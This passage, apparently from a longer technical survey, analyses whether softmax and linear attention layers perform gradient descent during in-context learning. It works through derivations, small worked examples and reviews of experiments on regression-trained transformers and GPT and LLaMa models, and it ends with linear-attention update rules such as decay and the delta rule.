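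This is a gradient step for a linear layer with an intercept, a constant $b$ added to the output $Wx$. The training inputs are the centred keys $k_i - \bar k$, and the targets are the values. One step of size 1 from zero on half the averaged squared error sets the intercept to $\bar v$ and the weights to $\frac1N \sum_i v_i (k_i - \bar k)^\top$. Applying the layer to $q$ gives the formula above. The same matrix and intercept then work for every query, as long as the scores stay small.

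In the running example, with keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and values $+1$ and $-1$, the mean value is 0. For the query $(\beta, 0)$, softmax attention gives $(e^\beta - 1)/(e^\beta + 1) = \tanh(\beta/2)$, and the gradient step gives $\beta/2$.

| $\beta$ | Softmax, $\tanh(\beta/2)$ | Gradient step, $\beta/2$ | Gradient step too large by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.04996 | 0.05 | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.25 | 2% |
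| 1 | 0.462 | 0.5 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.762 | 1 | 31% |

The usual division by $\sqrt d$ typically leaves scores of about 1 in size, where the approximation is already noticeably inaccurate.

Small scores also restore the additivity that the denominator removed. The extra demonstration with value 0 multiplied the softmax output by between 0.53 and 0.79, depending on the query, whereas an averaged loss would give a constant 2/3. With the same three queries scaled to one tenth of their length, the factors are 0.66, 0.65 and 0.68. The denominator is then close to $N$ for every query, so dividing by it has nearly the same effect as the factor $1/N$ in an averaged loss. In this regime the denominator is part of an ordinary step size that depends only on the length of the prompt.

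### Two heads with opposite signs

A head with small scores takes a small step. If the query is $q = \gamma x$ for a test input $x$ and a small number $\gamma$, the slope part of the output is proportional to $\gamma$. An output matrix can compensate by multiplying the output by a large number $\mu$, but this also multiplies the mean value $\bar v$. If the values in the running example are 2 and 0, then $\bar v = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, $\mu = 10$ and $x = (1, 0)$, the head outputs 10.5, of which only 0.5 comes from the slope.

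A second head solves this problem. It uses the opposite query, $-\gamma x$, and the opposite output scale, and the pair computes

$$\mu\,\big[A(\gamma x) - A(-\gamma x)\big] \approx \frac{2\mu\gamma}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N \big((k_i - \bar k)\cdot x\big)\, v_i .$$

The mean value cancels, and so does every error term of even order in $\gamma$. The step size is $2\mu\gamma$. In the example, with $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\mu = 5$, the two heads output $1.05$ and $0.95$, and five times their difference is $0.50$.

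The two heads together can also give negative weights, which a single softmax head can't. Here they give the first demonstration a weight of $+0.25$ and the second $-0.25$. Replacing $x$ with $-x$ exactly reverses the sign of the output at any score size.

Plain linear attention divided by $N$, however, gives $\frac12(1 \cdot 2 + 0 \cdot 0) = 1$ for this query, twice the output of the pair, because it doesn't centre the keys. The pair also removes the mean label, which would be a mistake in a task whose labels have a constant part. Output scales of $5.5$ and $-4.5$ would restore the mean and give 1.50, since the sum of the two scales sets the intercept and their difference sets the slope.

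He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, extend the construction to any linear attention layer. They show that $2H$ softmax heads can approximate $H$ linear heads, apart from a correction that contains the prompt's average token and disappears if the tokens average to zero. The drawback is that the approximation multiplies the difference of two nearly equal numbers by a large output scale.

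### Long prompts with Gaussian keys

The other regime allows scores of any size. Suppose the demonstrations are independent draws in which key and value are jointly Gaussian. Let $m$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the keys, $m_v$ the mean of the values, and $C$ the covariance matrix of values with keys. As the prompt grows, the sums in softmax attention, divided by $N$, settle at their expected values:

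$$A(q) \;\to\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{q\cdot k}\, v\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{q\cdot k}\big]} .$$

This ratio is the average of $v$ under a new distribution, which one obtains by multiplying the old density by $e^{q \cdot k}$ and rescaling it so that it integrates to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. For a single standard normal key, completing the square in the exponent shows its effect:

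$$-\frac{k^2}{2} + qk = -\frac{(k-q)^2}{2} + \frac{q^2}{2} .$$

The tilted density is still normal with variance 1, but its mean moves from 0 to $q$. In several dimensions, the mean moves from $m$ to $m + \Sigma q$ and the covariance stays the same.

For jointly Gaussian variables, the average value at a given key is a linear function of the key, $m_v + C\Sigma^{-1}(k - m)$. Putting in the new centre gives

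$$A(q) \;\to\; m_v + C\Sigma^{-1}\,\Sigma q = m_v + C q .$$

The limit is exactly linear in the query, for a query of any norm. In an infinite prompt, the average of the centred outer products $v_i(k_i - \bar k)^\top$ becomes $C$, so the limit is the same gradient step with an intercept as in the small-score case. The two cases agree because the terms that the small-score expansion leaves out are joint cumulants of the scores and values above second order, which are zero for Gaussian variables.

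Here the denominator $Z(q)$ has expected value $\exp(q\cdot m + \frac12 q^\top\Sigma q)$ per demonstration. Without the division, the output per demonstration would approach this factor times $m_v + Cq$, which is far from linear in $q$. Dividing by $Z(q)$ cancels the nonlinear factor that the exponential introduces, so the output approaches $m_v + Cq$.

In linear regression with noiseless labels $y = w \cdot x$ and inputs of mean zero, the limit is $w^\top \Sigma q$. A head that uses $q = \Sigma^{-1}x$ therefore outputs the correct answer $w \cdot x$. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ is a preconditioner, which corrects a gradient step for inputs varying more in some directions than in others.

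*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* builds its theory on this limit, which it credits to earlier work by Castin and colleagues. The argument also works if only the keys are Gaussian, provided that the average value is a linear function of the key.

A long prompt isn't enough to make softmax attention linear. If a prompt repeats the two demonstrations of the running example a million times, softmax still gives $\tanh(\beta/2)$ for the query $(\beta, 0)$, because repetition doesn't change the distribution of the keys. One-hot class labels fail the other condition, because the average label can't be a linear function of a key that ranges over the whole space. So the limit doesn't explain the classifiers that Dragutinović and colleagues trained, and a longer prompt wouldn't turn them into linear layers.

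### What large scores cost

A finite prompt only approximates the limit, and the quality of the approximation depends heavily on the query. When a few keys have much higher scores than the rest, the output rests on those few demonstrations. A standard measure of how many examples effectively contribute to a weighted average is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If all weights are equal, this is $N$. For Gaussian keys we can replace both sums by their expected values:

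$$N\,\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}\,e^{q\cdot k}\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,e^{2q\cdot k}} = N\,\frac{\exp(2\,q\cdot m + q^\top\Sigma q)}{\exp(2\,q\cdot m + 2\,q^\top\Sigma q)} = N \exp(-q^\top \Sigma q) .$$

The exponent $q^\top\Sigma q$ is the variance of the scores across the keys.

| Variance of the scores | Share of examples that count | Prompt length for 40 effective examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 90% | 44 |
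| 1 | 37% | 109 |
| 2 | 14% | 296 |
| 4 | 2% | 2,184 |

The formula is only rough for queries with large norm, because the sum of squared weights then depends mostly on keys near $m + 2\Sigma q$, and a short prompt may contain none. With 1,000 keys, the formula stops being reliable at a score variance of about 3.5.

Beyond that point, it matters again that softmax can't output anything outside the range of the values. If the keys are standard normal in one dimension and each value equals its key, the infinite prompt would output the query $q$ itself. But the largest of 1,000 such keys is typically about 3.2, so with that many keys the layer typically can't output more than about 3.2 for the query 4.

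The error bounds in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* have the same character. For a fixed query, the squared distance between the finite and the infinite prompt shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, but with a factor that grows exponentially in the squared length of the transformed query. Averaged over random queries, the bound becomes

$$c_1\,\frac{\ln N}{N^{c}},$$

leaving aside how it depends on the spread of the tokens. The unspecified exponent $c$ depends on the dimension and the weight matrices, so the bound doesn't say how long a prompt must be in practice. It covers tokens from any distribution with sufficiently thin tails, but outside the Gaussian case the infinite-prompt layer that it refers to needn't be linear. The paper proves similar bounds for the gradients with respect to the weights, which it needs to say anything about training.

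### What one head and two heads learn

He et al. trained layers with one or more softmax heads on linear regression. Each prompt had 40 examples in 5 dimensions, with standard normal inputs, a new random coefficient vector and label noise of variance 0.1. The test token attended only to the examples. After 500,000 training steps, each head could be described by two numbers, a scale $\omega$ on the dot product of inputs and a scale $\mu$ on the labels.

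A single head learned $\omega = 0.52$ and $\mu = 1.42$. With two heads, one had positive scales and the other had negative scales of the same size, about 0.13 for the scores and 3.5 for the labels. Training from random weights thus produced the pair constructed above. With four heads, one acted as the positive head, two together acted as the negative head, and the fourth had weights close to zero. All layers with two or more heads had nearly the same error, which was lower than a single head's.

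The cost of large scores explains why the single head behaves differently. He and colleagues approximate the loss by a simple formula. For one head, with noise variance $\nu$, it can be rearranged into

$$\nu + (1 - \mu\omega)^2 + \mu^2\,\frac{1 + \nu}{N\,e^{-d\omega^2}} .$$

The first term is noise in the test label, which no predictor can remove. The second is zero when the head's average prediction has the right slope. The third is the label variance divided by the effective number of examples, since $d\omega^2$ is the typical variance of the scores.

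The slope requires $\mu\omega$ to be close to 1, so a head with a smaller $\omega$ needs a larger $\mu$, which amplifies the random fluctuation of the average label. A larger $\omega$ reduces the effective number of examples. For a given slope, the best compromise minimizes $e^{d\omega^2}/\omega^2$, which gives $\omega = 1/\sqrt d$, or 0.45 here. The scores then have variance 1, and the effective number of examples is 37% of the total. He and colleagues credit this optimum to Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024). *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* proves that training converges for multi-head softmax attention on regression with Gaussian inputs, where each prompt combines several regression tasks and each head comes to specialize in one of them.

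Two heads of opposite sign avoid this compromise because the fluctuating average label cancels. Their scores can be arbitrarily small, so they keep nearly all the examples. In the approximate loss, the third term is $e \approx 2.7$ times as large for the best single head as for the best pair at the same slope. With 40 examples in 5 dimensions, the minimum loss is about 0.37 for one head and 0.22 for two, including 0.1 for the noise in each case.

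The limit of a pair with very small scores is what He and colleagues call debiased gradient descent, one step from zero weights on the squared error with centred inputs. The best step size in their approximation is

$$\eta^* = \frac{1}{1 + (1 + \nu)\,d/N},$$

which is 0.88 in their setup. The trained pair's step size, $2\mu\gamma$, is 0.89. They prove that for a fixed step size the difference between the pair and the gradient step shrinks in proportion to $\gamma$, up to logarithmic factors. Training does not reach $\gamma = 0$, though. The loss is almost flat along the direction in which $\gamma$ shrinks and $\mu$ grows, so the final value depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

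The error curves can't show whether the centring matters. The inputs have mean zero, so the average of 40 of them is small, and the trained layers' errors coincide with those of both plain and debiased gradient descent. The evidence for centring comes from the algebra and the learned weights.

Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, is optimal for this data and has a lower error than a single gradient step. For large problems with the same noise and the same eight examples per dimension, the paper's bound implies that the gradient step's error is at most about 2.1 times the optimal error.

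They then repeated the experiment, keeping the denominator but replacing the exponential with $1 + Cs$, $(1 + Cs)^2$ or $1 + \tanh s$, for several values of $C$. Every replacement produced a positive and a negative head, with step sizes between 0.88 and 1.01. These functions all have a positive value and a positive slope at zero, which is all that the small-score expansion uses, so the exact shape of the exponential hardly matters in this task.

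When the inputs were correlated, the pair learned a dense matrix in place of the scale $\gamma$. For long prompts, this matrix was close to a small multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$, the preconditioner required in the Gaussian limit.

### Is linear attention better at linear regression?

*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* compares a softmax layer with a linear layer whose output is divided by the number of examples, using the same kind of data in 5 dimensions. With identical random weights, the two layers' outputs and gradients became closer as the prompt grew. When both layers started from the same weights and trained on the same batches, their weights also stayed closer with longer prompts.

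The errors of both trained layers approached the noise level as prompts grew longer, and the approximate loss of He and colleagues explains why linear attention's lead narrowed. The excess error of a single softmax head comes mainly from the third term of that loss, which shrinks roughly as $1/N$, as does the corresponding term for linear attention. By the same formula, two softmax heads should close most of the gap. Training linear attention sometimes failed, however, and had to be restarted from different random weights.

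The paper also proves that a softmax layer can be trained to arbitrarily small error on noiseless linear regression with Gaussian inputs if the prompts are long enough. The result assumes gradient descent with infinitely small steps from a suitable small starting point. The theorem gives no rate and doesn't guarantee that the weights converge for any fixed prompt length.

He and colleagues concluded instead that softmax is better, because they changed the prompt length after training. They trained on 40 examples and tested on 10 to 100. As they added examples, the error of softmax attention kept falling, but the error of linear attention began to rise beyond 40. Linear attention had learned a fixed factor of about $1/40$, so doubling the prompt to 80 examples roughly doubles both the sum and the predicted slope. Softmax avoids this because it divides by a denominator close to the current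 number of examples. A linear layer that divides by the actual prompt length, as in the other comparison, would have the same advantage.

### Steps by construction and repeated steps

Softmax attention can also approximate gradient descent far from the linear regime. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* combines several softmax heads to approximate gradient descent for ridge regression and generalized linear models. An earlier result of this kind needed ReLU attention.

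The paper's basic technique uses large scores, unlike the small-score expansion. It divides the range of possible outputs into $p$ evenly spaced points, stores them as values, and makes the scores so large that softmax puts almost all its weight on one of them. For a target between $a$ and $b$, the error is at most $(b-a)/p$ plus a small term for the imperfect selection. The exponential and the denominator together act as a lookup. This shows that softmax doesn't prevent a transformer from computing a gradient step, but it gives no reason to expect that an ordinary trained layer computes one.

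Small errors in each step matter more when a model takes many steps. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, study a model that writes an estimate of the regression weights into its prompt and repeatedly improves it. This is a simple stand-in for chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a language model writes before its answer. With linear attention, each round is a gradient step on the examples, multiplied by a learned matrix.

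Their theory predicts that the error falls exponentially with the number of rounds, given enough training tasks and enough examples. With too few examples, the error levels off above zero. With too few training tasks, the learned matrix is inaccurate, and after some point further rounds make the estimate worse.

Takanami and Pehlevan then trained full linear and softmax layers on 50-dimensional problems and ran them for 20 rounds. Both showed the same three kinds of behaviour, but where the error fell, it fell more gradually with softmax than with the linear layer, where the decline was nearly exponential. They suggest that normalization may limit the size of each update, but they don't test this. The growing prompt could also contribute, because each new estimate adds a token, which with softmax takes some attention weight away from the examples.

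## Does the identity hold in language models?

Most pretrained language models use softmax attention, so their layers don't satisfy the linear-attention identity exactly. Experiments can still test whether demonstrations in a prompt change such a model the way gradient descent on them would. Early measurements showed a weak similarity, and later work found about as much in untrained models. Some newer language models use linear attention without a denominator in most of their layers. The identity is exact in those layers, but the loss used in the gradient step differs between designs.

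### Prompting and fine-tuning in GPT models

Dai and colleagues followed their derivation with experiments on two GPT models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Both models kept the softmax that the derivation had removed. They used six text classification datasets, four of them about sentiment or subjectivity.

For prompting, they used up to 32 demonstrations and chose the best of seven random draws by validation accuracy. For fine-tuning, they trained on the same demonstrations in the same order, with one gradient step per example, and changed only the key and value matrices. They also picked the learning rate by validation accuracy, and the values chosen for the smaller model ranged from 0.00016 to 0.2.

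Their main measurement was the attention output at the last token, which they recorded in every layer without demonstrations, with demonstrations in the prompt, and after fine-tuning. Subtracting the zero-shot output from each of the other two gives one update from prompting and one from fine-tuning. The cosine between these updates averaged 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger one, compared with about 0 for random updates.

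A cosine of 0.186 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, and 0.225 to 77 degrees. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so the similarity is not due to chance. However, the angles are much too large for the two procedures to be making the same change.

Other measurements appeared to show stronger agreement between prompting and fine-tuning, but the accuracy of prompting can explain some of it. Among the examples that fine-tuning got right and the zero-shot model got wrong, prompting was also right on 86% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. On the sentiment dataset SST2, this recall was 91.8% for the smaller model, no more than its 92.7% overall accuracy with a prompt would suggest. On SST5, which has five sentiment labels, recall was 66.7% and accuracy only 45.0%, so the two procedures agreed more than accuracy alone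 would predict. They also differed greatly in accuracy, with fine-tuning reaching just 73.9% on SST2.

Dai and colleagues also tried to use the analogy. Gradient descent with momentum averages gradients over time, so they added a moving average of the value vectors to attention and trained two 350-million-parameter models, one with the change and one without. Perplexity on 1,024-token inputs fell from 15.14 to 15.02, and average accuracy on six in-context tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. They count this as support for the gradient reading, but it is weak support because a moving average also gives recent tokens more influence, which they say is known to help language models.

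There is a deeper problem with the comparison, which would remain even if the models had used linear attention. The identity concerns a step on an imaginary matrix, $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}} = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$, built from the demonstrations alone. Fine-tuning changes $W_K$ and $W_V$. Let $X$ hold the activation vectors of the test input's own tokens. In the relaxed linear form, fine-tuning changes the head's matrix by

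$$(W_V + \Delta W_V)\, X X^{\top} (W_K + \Delta W_K)^{\top} - W_V X X^{\top} W_K^{\top}.$$

Every term contains $X$, so the change depends on the test input. The gradients that produce $\Delta W_K$ and $\Delta W_V$ come from the cross-entropy loss at the model's output, not from an inner-product loss inside one head. A model with linear attention could therefore satisfy the identity exactly and still have a low cosine.

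### Untrained models score about as well

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found that the comparison had two faults.

One fault lies in the formula. Dai and colleagues had scaled each attention output to length 1 before subtracting. Suppose the zero-shot output is $z$, and prompting and fine-tuning add two unrelated noise vectors of equal length, at right angles to each other and to $z$. The true cosine between these updates is 0. Let $s$ be the factor by which the noise lengthens the output. After scaling, the two outputs contain only $z/s$, so subtracting the unit-length zero-shot output leaves the same leftover multiple of $z$ in both updates. The cosine becomes

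$$\frac{s-1}{2s}.$$

Deutch and colleagues work out the case $s = 2$, which gives 1/4. Setting $s = 1.59$ gives 0.186, the value that Dai and colleagues reported for this model. Two unrelated updates, each about 1.24 times as long as the zero-shot output, would be enough to produce that value.

When Deutch and colleagues subtracted the raw outputs instead, the average similarity over the six tasks fell from 0.187 to 0.102. A bit more than half of it remained, so the real updates weren't necessarily noise.

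The other fault is the baseline. Random updates are easy to beat, so Deutch and colleagues ran the same procedure on models that had never been trained. One had entirely random weights. Another had random weights apart from the trained embeddings and layer normalization. They also changed the measure for attention scores, comparing how prompting and fine-tuning change the scores instead of comparing the scores themselves. Averaging their results over the five tasks for which they list all three models gives:

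| Model | Similarity of output updates | Similarity of score updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random, with trained embeddings and layer normalization | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Random | 0.09 | 0.15 |

An untrained model can't learn a task from a prompt, so the similarity of its output updates can't come from a learning algorithm acquired in training. The similarity is unsurprising given the algebra, since the linear-attention identity also holds for random keys and values. The last column is weaker evidence against Dai and colleagues, because the trained model does better there on average, though not on every task.

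Deutch and colleagues then point to a mismatch they call layer causality. With a prompt, the update to a layer's output depends only on the layers below it, whereas in fine-tuning the gradient for a layer passes back through all the layers above it. They tried a variant that removes the mismatch. It uses the model's final normalization and output matrix to turn each layer's output into a prediction of the next token, then updates that layer using only the error in its own prediction.

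This raised the similarity of the output updates from 0.102 to 0.167 and of the score updates from 0.267 to 0.336, though AGNews, a news-topic dataset, was an exception on both measures. The variant's gradients were far larger than ordinary ones, and they had not tuned the learning rate for it, so they could not rule out that such side effects explain the improvement. Still, a layer that corrects its own local error is much closer to the constructions of von Oswald and colleagues and of Cheng and colleagues than ordinary fine-tuning is.

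### Order and output distributions

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) make a broader criticism in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They distinguish the claim that some transformer weights make a forward pass equal to gradient descent from the claim that the weights of a model pretrained on ordinary text do so. Von Oswald and colleagues argued for the first claim using models trained directly on regression prompts, so their results provide little evidence about language models.

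Their definition rightly counts an algorithm as equivalent to in-context learning only if the weights it produces from the demonstrations give the model's prompted output for every test input. A query-dependent denominator violates this same requirement in a single layer.

Their main theoretical argument is that a gradient step on a batch gives the same weights whatever the order of the examples, but a language model's answer changes with the order of its demonstrations. They measured this on Meta's LLaMa-7B with ten orders of eight demonstrations on AGNews. The model's output probabilities varied more under prompting than under fine-tuning, including fine-tuning with SGD and Adam, two common variants of gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues reply that applying the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did, easily removes the discrepancy in principle. The measurements suggest that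 some of it remains in practice.

Sensitivity to the order of demonstrations does not isolate the effect of softmax. Within one layer, linear attention and softmax attention both add up contributions from the demonstrations, and neither sum depends on their order once the keys and values are fixed. Order affects the output through position information and through the layers below, where each demonstration can attend only to earlier tokens. A deep model with linear attention would therefore be sensitive to order too.

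Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs of prompting and fine-tuning directly. They gave LLaMa-7B one to eight demonstrations from four datasets, either in the prompt or as training data for 200 passes at several learning rates. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, where earlier theories had suggested the implicit learner might be. For each test input, they counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two procedures shared. Prompting and fine-tuning shared fewer of these tokens than two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders.

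Part of that gap arises because fine-tuning does badly with so few examples. It reached 42% on AGNews with eight demonstrations and 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that two hundred passes over eight examples is overfitting, and this has little in common with the one small step in the identity. The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that prompting amounts to ordinary fine-tuning, but it doesn't test whether a single layer takes a single step on some local loss.

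A further argument of theirs seems to me mistaken in its premise, or at least much weaker than it looks on paper.

The key and query matrices in von Oswald and colleagues' hand-built construction would be more than 99.99% zeros at the size of LLaMa-7B, while the model's real matrices are far denser. But sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating every activation vector in a linear attention layer, and the weight matrices to match, can make the matrices dense without changing the function the layer computes.

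### Tests on newer models

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, asked which simple classifier a language model given demonstrations most resembles. For each test text, they retrieved up to 30 of the most similar labelled examples. They put these in the prompts of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat, and gave the same examples to a nearest-neighbour vote and to logistic regression, which they chose to represent gradient descent.

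On AGNews with ten demonstrations, all five methods scored 88% or 89%, and GPT-4o-mini and the vote gave mostly the same labels, with a kappa of 0.87 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect). On SST2, the language models scored 90% or more and the simple classifiers about 72%. On average across all the tests, the language models agreed slightly more with the vote than with logistic regression. Narnoli and Surdeanu take this as evidence that attention behaves more like nearest neighbours than like gradient descent.

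The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The vote that Narnoli and Surdeanu report in detail is unweighted and covers all the demonstrations in the prompt, so it returns the most common label. One gradient step from zero on an intercept-only classifier returns the same label. More generally, dividing a kernel gradient step by $Z(x)$ never changes the top class, so predicted labels can't distinguish a softmax average from a gradient step on the same kernel. Logistic regression is also linear in the text embeddings, and they acknowledge that a nonlinear classifier trained by gradient descent might come closer.

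Their more useful finding is that, across the six datasets, agreement between GPT-4o-mini and the vote rose with the share of demonstrations that a human annotator judged relevant. The correlation was 0.80 at 20 demonstrations, calculated over six points with 50 test prompts per dataset. When the demonstrations were less relevant, the language models could still do well, probably by using what they had learned in pretraining. An update computed from the demonstrations alone would not explain that part of their accuracy.

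Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extend the idea to prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, makes each sampled answer more likely in proportion to its reward. Kaneko and Baldwin construct weight matrices with which self-attention forms a similar reward-weighted sum. They state that the correspondence concerns direction in the space of hidden states and is exact only under simplifying conditions. A match in direction does not determine the size of the step, which the denominator affects.

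### What layer normalization adds

Real transformer layers also contain layer normalization, which most of the theory leaves out. Ren and Liu omit it and residual connections for simplicity, and Dragutinović and colleagues trained their models without it. So the effects of layer normalization below follow from algebra, and the experiments on kernel gradient steps don't measure them.

The simplest version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries:

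$$N(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac1d \sum_{a} h_a^2}} .$$

RMSNorm rescales a vector of $d$ entries to length $\sqrt d$. LayerNorm, the original version, first subtracts the mean of the entries. Both usually then multiply each entry by a learned factor.

Many models normalize the activation vectors before attention. The linear-attention identity still holds, because $N(h)$ depends on only one token and can count as part of the feature map. In the example with keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and values $+1$ and $-1$, the stored matrix is still $(1, -1)$. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ both become $(1.41, 0)$, so the output is 1.41 for both. The layer is no longer linear in the original input, but it still uses the same matrix for every query.

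For softmax attention, the kernel is Gaussian and $Z(q)$ measures density only if all keys have the same length. Normalizing $h$ doesn't guarantee this, because the key matrix is applied afterwards. Some models rescale the queries and keys after the projection (QK normalization), which makes the Gaussian reading exact, apart from any learned factors.

Normalization after attention matters more for the step size. RMSNorm ignores positive factors, so $N(cu) = N(u)$ for any $c > 0$. Suppose a head's output goes straight into it. Softmax attention outputs $\sum_i \kappa(q,k_i)\, v_i$ divided by $Z(q)$, and the division disappears:

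$$N\!\Big(\frac{1}{Z(q)} \sum_i \kappa(q, k_i)\, v_i\Big) = N\!\Big(\sum_i \kappa(q, k_i)\, v_i\Big).$$

Suppose the values are the one-hot labels $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ of the same two demonstrations. For the query $(1,0)$, softmax attention gives $(0.73, 0.27)$ and the sum without a denominator gives $(2.72, 1)$. RMSNorm maps both to $(1.33, 0.49)$, so a softmax head and a kernel gradient step with any fixed step size give the same output after normalization. In the classifier of Dragutinović and colleagues, the adaptive step size improved the model's confidence but did not change its top class. With RMSNorm directly after the head, it would not affect the confidence either.

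Normalization cancels less than this in real layers. Several heads share a layer, each with its own denominator, and a common normalization can remove only a factor that all the heads share. The original transformer also adds the residual connection before normalizing, so the layer computes $N(h + A(q))$. If $h = (0, 1)$ and attention adds a multiple of $(1, 0)$, raising that multiple from 0.5 to 1 moves the first entry of the normalized vector from 0.63 to 1, while raising it from 10 to 20 moves the entry only from 1.407 to 1.412. So normalization undoes differences in step size when the update is large compared with $h$, and leaves them mostly in place when it is small.

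One recent result does include RMSNorm. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extend the theorem of Dherin and colleagues, in which a change to the feed-forward weights replaces the context. Let $z$ and $z_C$ be the normalized input to the feed-forward network without and with the context. Each of the network's input matrices changes by

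$$\Delta W = \frac{W (z_C - z)\, z^{\top}}{\lVert z \rVert^2} .$$

A further change to a learned scale vector in the block's final normalization compensates for the residual connection. Without learned factors, $\lVert z \rVert^2$ equals $d$ for every token, so the step size of Dherin and colleagues, which varied with the query, becomes the constant $1/d$. The matrix still depends on the query, because the direction of $z$ does.

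The identity has been tested on Google's Gemma 3 models, with text and images, and on Falcon, another open model. New weights were computed for every generated token, and the model was run without its context. In 32-bit arithmetic it produced the same tokens as the original model with the context. In 16-bit arithmetic the agreement on Gemma was 87.5%, and a more stable formula raised it to 100%. Since the theorem guarantees the match, these figures show the effect of rounding errors.

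Infinitely many weight changes would reproduce the same output, and Goldwaser and colleagues chose among them for simplicity and numerical stability. They write that being able to rewrite the output this way doesn't imply that the transformer runs this learning algorithm. They also mention concurrent work by Mazzawi and colleagues that tries to combine the changes for many tokens into one reusable change. That would be a harder test, because the combined change would have to work for tokens it was not computed from.

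### Language models without a denominator

A language model built with linear attention reads a text from left to right and keeps a matrix $S$ in each head. Writing $k_t$ and $q_t$ for the key and query after any feature map, the simplest rule is

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad \text{output} = S_t\, q_t .$$

Each token takes one gradient step on the inner-product loss, and the identity holds exactly at every position. The linear transformer of Katharopoulos and colleagues kept a second running sum for the denominator. Later designs dropped this sum for training reasons unrelated to the gradient-descent interpretation.

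In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) objected that the sum of positive terms in the denominator grows with the length of the text, which can make the layer unstable. They instead divided each query's and key's feature vector by the sum of its own entries. That sum depends on no other token, so dividing by it is part of the feature map and the identity still holds.

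Qin and colleagues (2022), in *The Devil in Linear Transformer*, attributed unstable gradients to the denominator. If the weight of token $i$ is $p_i = \kappa_i/Z$, its derivative with respect to $\kappa_i$ is $(1 - p_i)/Z$, which can grow without bound as $Z$ approaches zero. In softmax, $\kappa_i$ is the exponential of the score, so the derivative with respect to the score gains a factor of $\kappa_i$ and becomes $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is at most 1/4. Qin and colleagues removed the denominator and normalized the attention output instead. The resulting linear layer takes one exact gradient step and then applies a fixed function to the result. Unlike $Z(q)$, this function depends on nothing in the prompt beyond the layer's output.

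Without a denominator or some other control, $S$ grows as the text gets longer. One remedy is decay, which multiplies the old matrix by a number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 before each new entry:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

This is also an exact gradient step, with step size 1, on the inner-product loss plus a penalty $\frac{1-\alpha_t}{2}\lVert S \rVert^2$. The penalty gives the loss a lower bound, which it otherwise lacks. If $\alpha_t = 0.9$ at every token, a demonstration from 50 tokens earlier keeps only 0.5% of its weight. A model that has to use long prompts therefore needs $\alpha_t$ much closer to 1, or a gate that sets $\alpha_t$ according to the token.

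The other remedy is the delta rule, a squared-error gradient step on one example at a time, which Schlag and colleagues brought to linear transformers:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, (v_t - S_{t-1} k_t)\, k_t^{\top}.$$

For each token, the layer stores only the difference between the value and its current output for the key. If the keys have length 1, a step of size $\beta_t$ multiplies the error on the current token by $1 - \beta_t$, so the step can't overshoot when $\beta_t$ is between 0 and 1. The rule is then normalized least mean squares with a learned rate. The step size $\beta_t$ is adaptive in the ordinary sense, because it depends on the token the layer is learning from and doesn't change with later queries.

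Each update depends on the result of the previous one, which makes the rule slow to train on parallel hardware. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, solved this by rewriting the chain of updates as a product of simple matrices that a computer can process in blocks. Gated DeltaNet, a later design, first multiplies the matrix by a decay factor $\alpha_t$, then takes the squared-error step from the shrunken matrix.

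These rules give different outputs on the running example. The table gives each rule's output for the query $(1,0)$ after the two demonstrations and after a third with key $(1,0)$ and value 0. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.9.

| Rule | Two demonstrations | With the extra one | Loss behind the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | Inner product |
| Decay | 0.90 | 0.81 | Inner product with a penalty on size |
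| Delta rule | 0.90 | 0.09 | Squared error |
| Delta rule with decay | 0.81 | 0.07 | Squared error, after shrinking |
| Softmax | 0.46 | 0.27 | None with one matrix, unless an extra output supplies $Z$ |

A value of 0 adds nothing to the plain sum, but under the delta rule it is a new label that contradicts the old one, so the layer overwrites what it had stored. If the contradicting demonstration comes first, the output is 0.90. The output of a single delta-rule layer therefore depends on the order of its demonstrations, unlike that of a single softmax layer without position information.

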